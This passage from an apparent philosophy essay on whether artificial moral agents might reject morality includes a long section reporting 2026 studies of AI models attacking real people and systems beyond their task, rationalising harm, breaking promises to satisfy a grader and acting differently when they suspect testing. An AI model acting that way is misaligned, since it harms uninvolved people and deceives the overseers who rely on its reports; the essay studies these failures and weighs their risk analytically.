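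Some constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out of agency. Silverstein defends constitutivism but thinks this reply fails, since people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. In his view, an agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, as a soldier does when he considers throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. But the soldier asks this as an agent, so the norms of agency determine the answer, even if it is to stop being one. A shmagent cannot act for reasons, so it has none and cannot sensibly ask for them. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* also argues that agency can give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent.

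This may answer Enoch, but it does not show that the norms of agency are moral ones. Constitutivists disagree about what those norms are. Korsgaard holds that an agent constitutes itself by acting, while David Velleman holds that action aims at intelligibility, roughly at doing what makes sense to the agent. Adding the false charge could make sense to a caretaker devoted to efficiency. Engineers might also build a machine that plans and sends bills but lacks the feature Korsgaard's argument relies on. If Silverstein is right, this machine would have no more reasons for action than a squirrel, but it could still overcharge the widow.

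### Knowing what is wrong and being moved by it

Moral realists believe there are moral facts. If they are right, the caretaker might discover that the false charge is wrong, much as it might discover a leak. Realists disagree about what would happen next.

Some philosophers think that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be motivated to act on it. J. L. Mackie attributed an extreme version to Plato, on which anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has an overriding motive to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* explains that philosophers who hold the view today make the weaker claim that the judgement always brings some motivation, at least in a rational person, though a stronger desire can outweigh it. This rules out a rational amoralist, who would make moral judgements without being moved by them. If the caretaker said that overcharging was wrong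 but was not moved at all, it would resemble a criminal who tells the judge that he did "wrong" only to get a shorter sentence. On this view, a rational machine that really grasped the moral facts would have some motive to respect them.

Smith supports this view by pointing out that people's motives usually follow their judgements. If someone who protests outside an abortion clinic comes to believe that abortion is permissible, we expect them to stop protesting.

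Opponents answer that this link may be reliable in human beings without being necessary. They give the example of an aid worker who decides after twenty years that she has done enough. She is not depressed, and she still sincerely believes that she ought to help the sick and poor, but the belief no longer moves her. David Brink, a realist, argues that moral motivation can be widespread and predictable because it rests on deep features of human psychology, such as sympathy. If he is right, the caretaker, which has no sympathy, could know more about ethics than anyone alive and still be an amoralist.

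Some brain research favours Brink's side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roskies (2003) used evidence from patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, to argue that moral belief does not guarantee motivation. Schroeder and colleagues concluded from the neuroscience of motivation that beliefs without desires do not appear to control moral behaviour. But this evidence comes from human brains, and an engineer might be able to connect a machine's judgements to its actions more tightly.

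Mackie was not a realist. According to his error theory, moral claims are about properties that would give everyone reason to act, whatever they wanted. He argued that nothing has such properties, so moral claims are systematically false. If he was right, the caretaker could become a moral sceptic simply by reasoning well, and everyone who still believed in moral facts would be mistaken. Of the positions described here, error theory is the one on which greater ability would lead most directly to scepticism, and philosophers have not agreed on a refutation. But it does not support the argument from incomplete rules, because on Mackie's view a complete and consistent morality would be just as false.

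### Would a sceptic behave badly?

An agent could doubt that there are any moral truths and still treat people well. Williams's account of motivation allows for this, since he insisted that an agent's desires and projects need not be egoistic. The debate about amoralists offers little evidence of how real sceptics behave, because it is mostly about whether amoralists are possible. Suppose two caretakers both decide that no moral claim is true. One is fond of the widow and goes on billing her correctly. The other cares only about efficiency and adds the false charge, but if Brink is right, it might have done the same while it still believed in morality.

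The answer therefore depends largely on how an agent's concern for people is related to its moral beliefs. Smith argues that a good person cares directly about the welfare of others. He says that someone who cares only about doing what is right, and helps a friend for that reason, has "a fetish or moral vice". Critics reply that a good person can have both motives. Sigrun Svavarsdottir adds that a wish to help may begin as part of a wish to be moral and later become independent of it.

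An agent designed with a desire to act morally as its only good motive, like MU14, would lose that motive if it stopped believing in morality. It would then have no good motive left, unless its concern for people had become independent of that desire in the way Svavarsdottir describes. An agent designed to care directly about people would still have that concern.

But direct concern does not fully replace moral rules. The caretaker that is fond of the widow might overcharge a stranger on the fifth floor to spare the widow a rent increase. It might lie to the tenant's sister for what it believed was her own good. Rules about honesty and fairness protect people an agent does not like, and a sceptic has no such rules to follow when it does not care about someone. A kind sceptic would probably be safer to live with than a believer who cared about nobody, but less dependable than a kind believer.

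### Moral disagreement without scepticism

An agent might also depart from human morality because it takes morality seriously. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that machines should reason about which ends are good as well as how to achieve them. They are responding to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that machines should try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it. They prefer this to giving machines fixed goals, but object that people sometimes want things that are not especially good, and that a machine should be able to judge this for itself. By their standard, the caretaker that wants only efficiency is not really intelligent, however cleverly it finds the money. A machine that met their standard would sometimes disagree with its makers on moral grounds.

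Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, argues that such disagreements would probably grow until people and machines could no longer understand each other. People hold many of their values through habit, and habits involve the body as well as the mind, which is why breaking one can be as painful as giving up smoking. Surprise plays an important part in changing people's moral views, for example when meeting a stranger makes them question how they see the world. Delacroix doubts that computers could form habits of this kind, and so expects them to change their moral outlook faster and by a different process. Engineers could address the speed by slowing the machines down, but Delacroix thinks the different process would also take machines in a different moral direction, and considers this reason enough to doubt that autonomous moral agents are desirable.

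The philosopher Regina Rini is more relaxed about this prospect and compares such machines to teenagers. Rini would accept that they might make moral decisions that none of us find acceptable, provided they could give intelligible reasons. Delacroix would be this tolerant of teenagers but not of machines, whose reasons might in time stop making sense to us.

A difference in process does not by itself lead to a difference in values. One person may come to oppose factory farming after visiting a slaughterhouse and another after reading a philosophical argument, and the two can still agree and understand each other. Delacroix's prediction is more plausible if, as she believes, ethics is a work in progress with no final answer. If there are moral facts that any good reasoner can discover, people and machines might reach them by different routes. Delacroix also admits that she could only speculate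 about whether a computer could ever experience breaking a habit as people do. Podschwadek briefly considers agents whose reasoning would seem alien to us but sets them aside, remarking that no contemporary conception of morality would apply to them either.

Even when both sides understand each other, it may be hard to tell who is right. Suppose a caretaker with plenty of concern for others concludes that poisoning the rats in the cellar is a serious wrong, and refuses to call the exterminator. The tenants could check its beliefs about how rats suffer and see whether it sticks to its principle when it has something to lose. These checks might expose a factual mistake or a convenient excuse, but an agent can be well informed and consistent and still be wrong. The tenants could also apply Rini's test and ask whether its reasons are intelligible. But bad arguments can be intelligible too, and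 people who have never questioned a practice may at first make little sense of a good argument against it.

Comparing the caretaker's view with what most people do would not help much, because by that standard the first people to object to a cruel practice would always count as mistaken. Delacroix makes a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine infers what to value from observed behaviour. Such a machine would probably reinforce existing practice, because it would likely miss the significance of isolated acts of civil disobedience or moral courage. The tenants and the caretaker would have to argue about the rats as people argue about any moral question, except that the caretaker's makers could end the argument by reprogramming the caretaker.

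## What do existing AI systems show about the risk?

Existing AI systems are most likely not full moral agents, so nobody has yet seen one reflect on its moral rules and decide whether to keep them. But companies have built systems that can state moral rules, apply them to new cases and work for hours without supervision. In 2026 several of these systems did things that they themselves described as harmful when asked. These failures are relevant to Podschwadek's question because anyone building a full moral agent might well start from the same training methods, and would then face the problems those methods tend to produce.

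Existing AI systems are better evidence about some failures than others. If a system ignores a moral reason because of how its makers trained it, a more reflective successor might do the same. But a system that cannot revise its principles cannot reject them on reflection, so a lack of moral sceptics among current systems would be weak evidence that future systems won't reject morality.

### Telling the failures apart

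A harmful act looks much the same whatever caused it, so researchers have to change a possible cause and see whether the system's behavior changes too. If the system acted on a factual error, correcting the error should stop it. If its moral motivation is weak, the correction will change its statements about the act but won't stop it from acting.

A system's weak moral motivation doesn't explain what outweighed the moral reason. Training can give a system an aim that nobody intended, such as getting a high score, and this aim may drive its conduct. Researchers can test for this by changing which actions would serve the aim and checking whether the system's behavior changes. A system can have both weak moral motivation and a competing aim, and often one will explain the other.

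Reasoned rejection, which here includes moral disagreement and outright scepticism, is harder to establish. The system would have to give a reason against the moral rule itself and act on that reason. "This person is not real" does not qualify, since someone who says it may still accept that hurting real people is wrong. The evidence would be stronger if the system held the same view when it had nothing to gain from it.

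### An attack on a real person

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

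UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the exercise's designers had invented them. If it had simply mistaken real people for fictional ones, that would be a factual error, like the care robot misreading the dispenser.

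Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in simulation. On long tasks, a model's record of its work is periodically condensed into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying realistic responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

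After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A simple factual error cannot explain these results, because the model could report the relevant facts and draw the right conclusion from them. But the conclusion did not guide its actions, much as MU14 still knew the rule about the taser after it lost belief C. Information about the victim had stopped none of the attacks, while the explicit prohibition stopped most of them. An agent that took the maintainer's interests as a reason in themselves would have refrained without the prohibition.

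This looks like weak moral motivation, but the model gave its verdict in answer to a question and may never have formed it while working. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model attacked. In the other runs, the model may not have considered harm at all. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's training in good conduct carried over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

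Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions, so some of the gap depends on wording. The replays were also simulations, and any model that suspected this was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often.

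### Excuses that leave the rule in place

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered no and gave bad reasons. They identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would probably have this file too.

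Some of the justifications contained a moral premise. Mythos 5 argued that a legitimate exercise would never require attacking an uninvolved person, so this person must be part of the exercise. The argument is circular, because Mythos 5 assumed that the designers wanted the attack. Mythos 5 also treated the rule it was breaking, that attacking a stranger is wrong, as obvious, and adjusted its view of the facts until the rule no longer applied.

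Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and think the motive was probably to complete the task. People reason the same way when they decide that a shop will never miss the money. A moral sceptic would not need such an excuse, except perhaps to satisfy an overseer.

That exception matters because these justifications came from answers to questions, and a system that did not care about the maintainer might have learned which answers people accept. However, a preliminary analysis of the model's reasoning before it answered found similar bad inferences, which makes it less likely that the model was just giving answers it expected the questioner to accept. The analysis does not rule this out, since a language model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts.

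### When correcting the model changed what it did

In September 2026 Anthropic published a study of four other incidents, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*. Its models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. All four incidents involved attacks on real outside systems.

Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to making an honest mistake. It was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When Anthropic replayed the discovery, the model acted against the company's systems in about 69% of runs. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and in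 most of those runs the model only read data. A direct note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

Opus 4.7 was therefore mistaken about what it had permission to do, and correcting the mistake mostly changed its conduct. It was also careless, because in its reasoning it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the replays, although it could see that the question mattered once someone raised it.

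Mythos 5 behaved differently in its own incident, when it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic replayed the point where the model committed to this plan. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

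A single unambiguous statement that Mythos 5 was affecting the real internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated place to publish it. This seems to conflict with UK AISI's finding that 16 clarifications had no effect. The placement of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent output the model had seen, whereas UK AISI put the clarifications in a long summary of work already under way.

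Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation. When a reminder to stay within the scope of the task was the last thing Mythos 5 read, it made the model stop in 90% of replays. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The rule had not changed and nobody had argued against it, so its weaker influence once the model was busy again fits weak motivation much better than rejection.

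In the incident with an unreleased research model, the harm seems to have come from a competing aim, finishing the task. The machine it was supposed to attack had shut down, so the model searched for others and broke into strangers' systems. Anthropic replayed the moment of the shutdown with an added instruction that allowed the model to end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model gave up the task within four turns. It apparently was not targeting anyone in particular, but kept trying to finish the task without the option to stop.

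### Honesty that depends on the grader

Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

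Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these two possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while the leaders of OpenAI want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but keeping the promise meant failing a coding task.

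The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to deceive. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its conduct.

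To check whether the late version was simply better at absorbing the documents, Højmark and colleagues used the same method with harmless matters of coding style and set different authorities against each other. Over the training run, the models sided increasingly with the grader against users, company leaders and the law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader. A second test of honesty, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern as the broken-promise test.

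This is the clearest evidence of a competing learned aim. In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that the company's leaders regard any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the grader would only run tests on the code, made the promise, and broke it, calling its plan "explicit deception". It did not argue that honesty doesn't matter. The runs in which it kept its word don't show that it endorsed honesty either, since its position was much like MU14's when MU14 left Frank alone only because it feared the scrapyard.

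OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and a model with safety training might do better. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training is enough to remove the tendency, because a model disposed to satisfy its grader can learn to give the answers this training rewards.

Anthropic's evidence on training is more mixed. Anthropic tested its models in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI models had carried out on the company Hugging Face. None of its eight released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat for reward attacked in 38% of runs. This may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in one setting spreads to others. However, Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and milder forms of it did not become more common during training.

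### Changes of mind

Podschwadek worried about an agent that changes its mind about morality. The incidents include changes of mind, some of which happened without anyone arguing with the model. Anthropic paused the record of Mythos 5's incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package, at around its 1,400th.

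The share of Mythos 5's answers acknowledging real effects jumped back to about 40% after the record of its work was condensed a second time. This suggests that the earlier decline depended on the text the model had in context, since an agent that had thought the matter through would be expected to keep its conclusion. The change also concerned whether anyone was getting hurt, not whether hurting people is wrong.

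The effects of direct questioning varied greatly between models. Opus 4.7 usually said it had permission to attack the real company, but when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

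In a case closer to ethics, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. Anthropic says the model rationalised what it did. This again looks like weak motivation or a competing aim, since a model that explains why its own case is acceptable still judges price-fixing to be wrong.

To show that an argument had changed a model's moral views, an experimenter would have to rule out the possibility that the model was just being agreeable. One way would be to give the model equally fluent good and bad arguments on both sides of a moral question and see whether only the good ones changed its answers. The experimenter would then need to check whether its behavior also changed, and whether that change lasted into a new task.

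The same goes for what models say about whether there are moral facts. A language model can reproduce Mackie's case for error theory and the replies to it, so a sceptical answer might only reflect which arguments the question prompted. Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its conduct even on the much simpler question of whether it was about to harm someone. A model's professed moral scepticism would be worth worrying about if it led the model to treat people differently.

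### Why these results give no rate of scepticism

None of these cases shows reasoned rejection of morality. Anthropic's simulations of the hacking exercise are the closest to a direct test of this. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, but in those runs it never stated in its reasoning that both the systems and the people it was dealing with were real. It always had some explanation of why nobody was being hurt, which a model that had rejected the rule against harming people would not have needed.

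These tests do not show that the rate of scepticism is zero. The researchers designed them to provoke unauthorised attacks and biased reasoning, so a sceptic that behaved well for other reasons would have passed. In UK AISI's wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. But the main reason it gave was that the attack would run into practical obstacles, so we can infer little about its morals from its restraint.

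There is also no sensible denominator for calculating a rate of moral failure. Anthropic found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, but it was searching for signs of internet access, not for moral failure in general. In the simulations, by contrast, a program was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in ordinary use. Repeated runs of one model show how often that model fails in a given situation, but they are not a sample of different agents, and the next model may be quite different.

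Even the rates of ordinary misconduct are hard to interpret. In UK AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The drop might reflect a great moral improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to this suspicion.

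## Can a small average risk be justified by the benefits?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often full moral agents would reject morality. A producer might reply that the exact figure matters little as long as it is small. Podschwadek first answers this way, suggesting that society might accept a few bad agents if artificial moral agents were useful and, on average, about as reliable as people.

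There is a serious case that the benefits can justify a small average risk. Hospitals hire nurses even though a very small number of nurses have deliberately harmed patients. We accept this risk because far more patients would suffer for lack of care if hospitals stopped hiring. Anyone who accepts it from people but not from machines needs to explain why. Refusing to build the machines could also harm people, such as a nursing home resident who falls at night when nobody is on duty to help her.

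The simplest test is whether an agent's benefit, b, is greater than p × h, where p is the chance that it rejects morality and h is the harm it does if that happens. If so, building the agent is worthwhile. Suppose each agent brings 1 unit of benefit, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting morality, and would then do 500 units of harm. The expected harm is half a unit, so the agent passes.

This test should count only the benefit that moral autonomy adds, since a robot that cannot reconsider its rules could still bring a resident her heart tablet. Podschwadek expected autonomy to help in situations that the rules do not settle. These might be common in a hospital, where staff often have to decide which patient comes first, but rare for a machine that cleans floors. The test also needs an estimate of harm that is separate from how often the agent goes wrong. An agent that goes wrong as often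 as a nurse could still be more dangerous, because it might look after a thousand patients while she looks after twelve.

### The same average in four different fleets

Suppose a producer sells 100,000 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting morality. The expected number of rejecters is 100. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the actual number will very probably be between 80 and 120. The producer could set aside money for the victims, and hospitals could train their staff to deal with an occasional agent that rejects morality.

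Now suppose that all 100,000 agents share one disposition, so there is a 99.9% chance that none of them ever rejects morality and a 0.1% chance that they all do. The expected number of agents that reject morality is still 100, and each agent still passes the test.

If the total harm is the sum of the harm each agent does, the expected harm is the same in both fleets. But harm could easily grow faster than the number of failures. When one care robot stops caring about its patients, the staff can switch it off and another robot can take over its round. If every care robot in the country stopped caring in the same week, there would be too few staff to take over, and the replacement robots would have the same problem.

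Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of agents that fail together. That square averages about 10,100 in the independent fleet and 10 million in the fleet with one disposition, so expected harm is about 990 times higher in the second. If the independent fleet does 50,000 units of expected harm and produces 100,000 units of benefit, the other fleet does about 49.5 million units of expected harm for the same benefit, although its individual agents are no less reliable.

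But harm might grow more slowly than the number of failures if a producer could recall the whole fleet as easily as one robot, and then the fleet with one disposition would be the better choice. The producer therefore has to know how failures would combine, which p does not measure.

Most fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out the relevant formula in a study of AI trading agents. If N agents each have variance σ² and their average pairwise correlation is ρ, the variance of their average behaviour is

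(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the fleet grows, but the second stays the same. In a fleet of 100,000, a correlation of only 1% raises the standard deviation of the number of rejecters from 10 to about 316.

Even after measuring this correlation, the producer would not know how likely the whole fleet is to fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that groups of models with the same error rates and the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often every model is wrong at once. The two middle rows of this table illustrate this with fleets that both have an average pairwise correlation of about 1%.

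| How the 100,000 agents fail | Expected number | Standard deviation | Chance that all fail | Expected harm if it grows with the square (independent fleet = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 100 | 10 | practically zero | 1 |
| In 100 independent batches of 1,000, each failing as a unit | 100 | 316 | practically zero | 11 |
| Independently, except for a 1 in 100,000 chance that all fail at once | 100 | 316 | about 0.001% | 11 |
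| All together or not at all | 100 | 3,161 | 0.1% | 990 |

Banks face a similar problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) asks whether agents built on the same model could together exceed a bank's risk tolerance even if each looked acceptable on its own.

### Would moral failures have a common cause?

Podschwadek's agents reject morality because of an argument, and other agents could accept the same argument. Suppose one caretaker finds a conflict between its rules and concludes that none of them gives it any reason to act. A copy with the same rules and standards of reasoning would probably draw the same conclusion from that conflict. The first caretaker could also explain its reasoning to the others. Copies would have different experiences, so they might reject morality over several years instead of all in one week, but they would all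 be vulnerable to the same argument.

People's moral failures also cluster, as in mobs and wars, but people differ in upbringing and temperament, and usually some refuse to join in. Writers on machine ethics point out that one manufacturer's system may operate worldwide, so a mistake that is minor in each machine can add up to a very serious problem. They also note that we accept a certain average reliability from people partly because we have learned to predict and manage human mistakes. An employer can check a nurse's references and notice when she starts coming to work drunk. A machine may fail in situations where a person would not, and the employer may not know which warning signs to look for. A robot could therefore be harder to manage than a nurse with the same failure rate.

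Research on current models can show whether separately built systems tend to make the same mistakes, though these are mistakes about facts and reasoning, not rejections of morality. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when these came from different companies and had different designs.

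Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Using other AI systems to watch for bad agents may be less reliable than a producer hopes, because the systems can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli calculated that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones.

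*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions how much such figures prove. Students at different schools may all miss the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, the unexplained correlation between models shrank greatly and in some cases became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would also make a question look hard. For one of their main datasets, they could not tell whether question difficulty or shared blind spots explained the correlation.

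If 100,000 robots mishandle the same moral question because it is hard, their victims are no better off than if the robots had all learned the same error in training. But the cause of the error affects the remedy. Buying robots from several suppliers could help against a flaw in one company's training but would do little about a question that every company's robots get wrong.

Ross and colleagues found that shared reasoning can be a benefit or a danger. In their simulated market, prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, which contained a false claim that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. A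 persuasive bad argument about ethics might similarly affect a fleet of moral agents, although a simulated market is weak evidence for this.

Using different models can make common-cause failure less likely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discusses how to insure AI agents, points out that providers maintain several families of models and that most application developers keep backups from other providers. But a backup helps only if it works when the main system fails, and the results on accurate models suggest that this may happen less often as models improve. Buyers may also have little reason to seek variety. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off. Similarly, each hospital might sensibly buy the most reliable robot on the market,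 but then all the hospitals' robots would share the same weakness.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that agents built on the same model may fail together, but finds little evidence of this so far in deployed systems. A producer therefore has good reason to plan for common-cause failure, but has no reliable estimate of how likely it is.

### Who gains, and who might be hurt?

The test b > p × h adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. Suppose MU14 saves its owners a lot of money but has a small chance of tasering Frank. If the savings are large enough, MU14 passes the test even if Frank gets nothing.

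The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked whether people have a right not to be put at risk by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them. Without such a right, it is hard to explain how someone wrongs a sleeping neighbour by playing Russian roulette on him when the gun does not fire. But if the right covers every risk, nobody may drive to the shops, since driving always puts pedestrians in some danger.

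Sven Ove Hansson, who works on the ethics of risk, holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risks by others, but that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, because most people who face its dangers also benefit from deliveries and ambulances. A nursing-home resident might likewise gain from having robots on duty at night. Frank's employer would have to show that Frank also gains from a system that includes MU14, and could not do so by citing the company's profits.

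Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits an action. They compare individual people's complaints instead of adding them together. They disagree about whether to make the comparison before or after people know how a risk has turned out.

Suppose 100,000 households each receive a robot that does an hour of chores a day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crippling its owner. According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the ex ante view bases each person's claim on what they can expect from a policy beforehand. On this view, if the expected benefit outweighs the risk for every household, nobody has a strong complaint. Frick (2015) defends a version of this view in *Contractualism and social risk*. The ex post view bases claims on what eventually happens to people. About 100 owners will be crippled, and each of them has a much stronger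 complaint than anyone who would have to do their own chores without a robot.

The ex post view explains why the losers matter, but it seems to forbid too much, including the use of delivery vans, which also kills some people for the convenience of others. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view but treats this as a problem it has to solve.

The ex ante view has the opposite difficulty. Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that it gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. If the factory keeps a list of the 100 faulty robots in a locked drawer, every household faces the same good bet until someone reads the list. Then 100 households have terrible prospects and strong complaints, although the same people would be hurt either way. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of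 a risky practice should receive compensation.

Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests instead discounting a complaint only by the objective chance of harm, not by people's ignorance. This could matter a great deal for artificial agents. If 100 robots leave the factory already certain to reject morality, their owners are not taking part in a lottery, even if nobody can identify those owners. But if rejection depends on later chance events, every owner faces an objective risk.

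Simple versions of the two main views also have trouble with common-cause failure. If all the agents in a fleet share one disposition, each household still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Its prospects are worse than with independent failures only if help is harder to get when everyone else needs it too. An ex post view based only on the probability that someone would be hurt would even favor the shared disposition, because there is a 99.9% chance that nobody is hurt, while with independent failures somebody practically certainly will be. Anyone who thinks that 100,000 simultaneous victims would be a special kind of disaster has to count that separately.

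### Are these agents like aeroplanes?

Podschwadek's comparison with aeroplanes accurately describes how people behave, since almost everyone uses potentially lethal technologies when the risk is small enough. But flying differs from living among autonomous moral agents in ways that affect whether the risk is permissible.

Airline passengers usually choose to fly, knowing that aeroplanes sometimes crash, because they want to reach their destination. But a resident with dementia may not understand what kind of robot is giving her the tablets, and another resident may have nowhere else to live. Although Frank could resign, a worker who needs his wages has not freely accepted every danger in the building.

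Aeroplanes also endanger people on the ground who never agreed to the risk, so consent cannot be the whole justification for flying. However, most of the people who die in air crashes are on board, whereas a robot that has stopped caring about people could harm anyone it meets, including people who had no part in the decision to buy it. Cars, for example, are a closer comparison because they kill pedestrians, and societies permit them under speed limits, licences and compulsory insurance.

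The largest difference is that airlines and regulators have records of decades of flights and detailed investigations of crashes, whereas nobody has observed even one full artificial moral agent. If failures were independent, a producer could run about 3,000 agents throughout their working lives, see no rejections, and be 95% confident that p, the probability of rejection, was below 1 in 1,000. If all the agents shared one disposition, the 3,000 would be no better evidence than one. With a correlation of 1% between agents, they would be worth about 97 independent agents by the formula that Kohli used for counting votes, and adding more copies could never raise that number above 100.

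Aviation has also had common-cause failures. In 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, regulators grounded the type worldwide without waiting to see whether its average safety record was still tolerable. The grounding worked because the crashes gave a clear warning and regulators could keep the aeroplanes out of service. An agent that had rejected morality might behave well until it could gain by behaving badly, and might try to stop people from switching it off.

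### Limited, justified and open to revision

The average-risk answer might be defensible under a stricter standard. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) propose one for robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. They argue that nobody can align such robots perfectly with human values, so designers should ask when the remaining failures are acceptable. They compare this with building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, but the designer can make sure they do not fall far or land on anything hard.

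Their proposal concerns residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after designers have taken precautions. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge this risk acceptable, but does not fully specify how. Van Lier and colleagues suggest three conditions:

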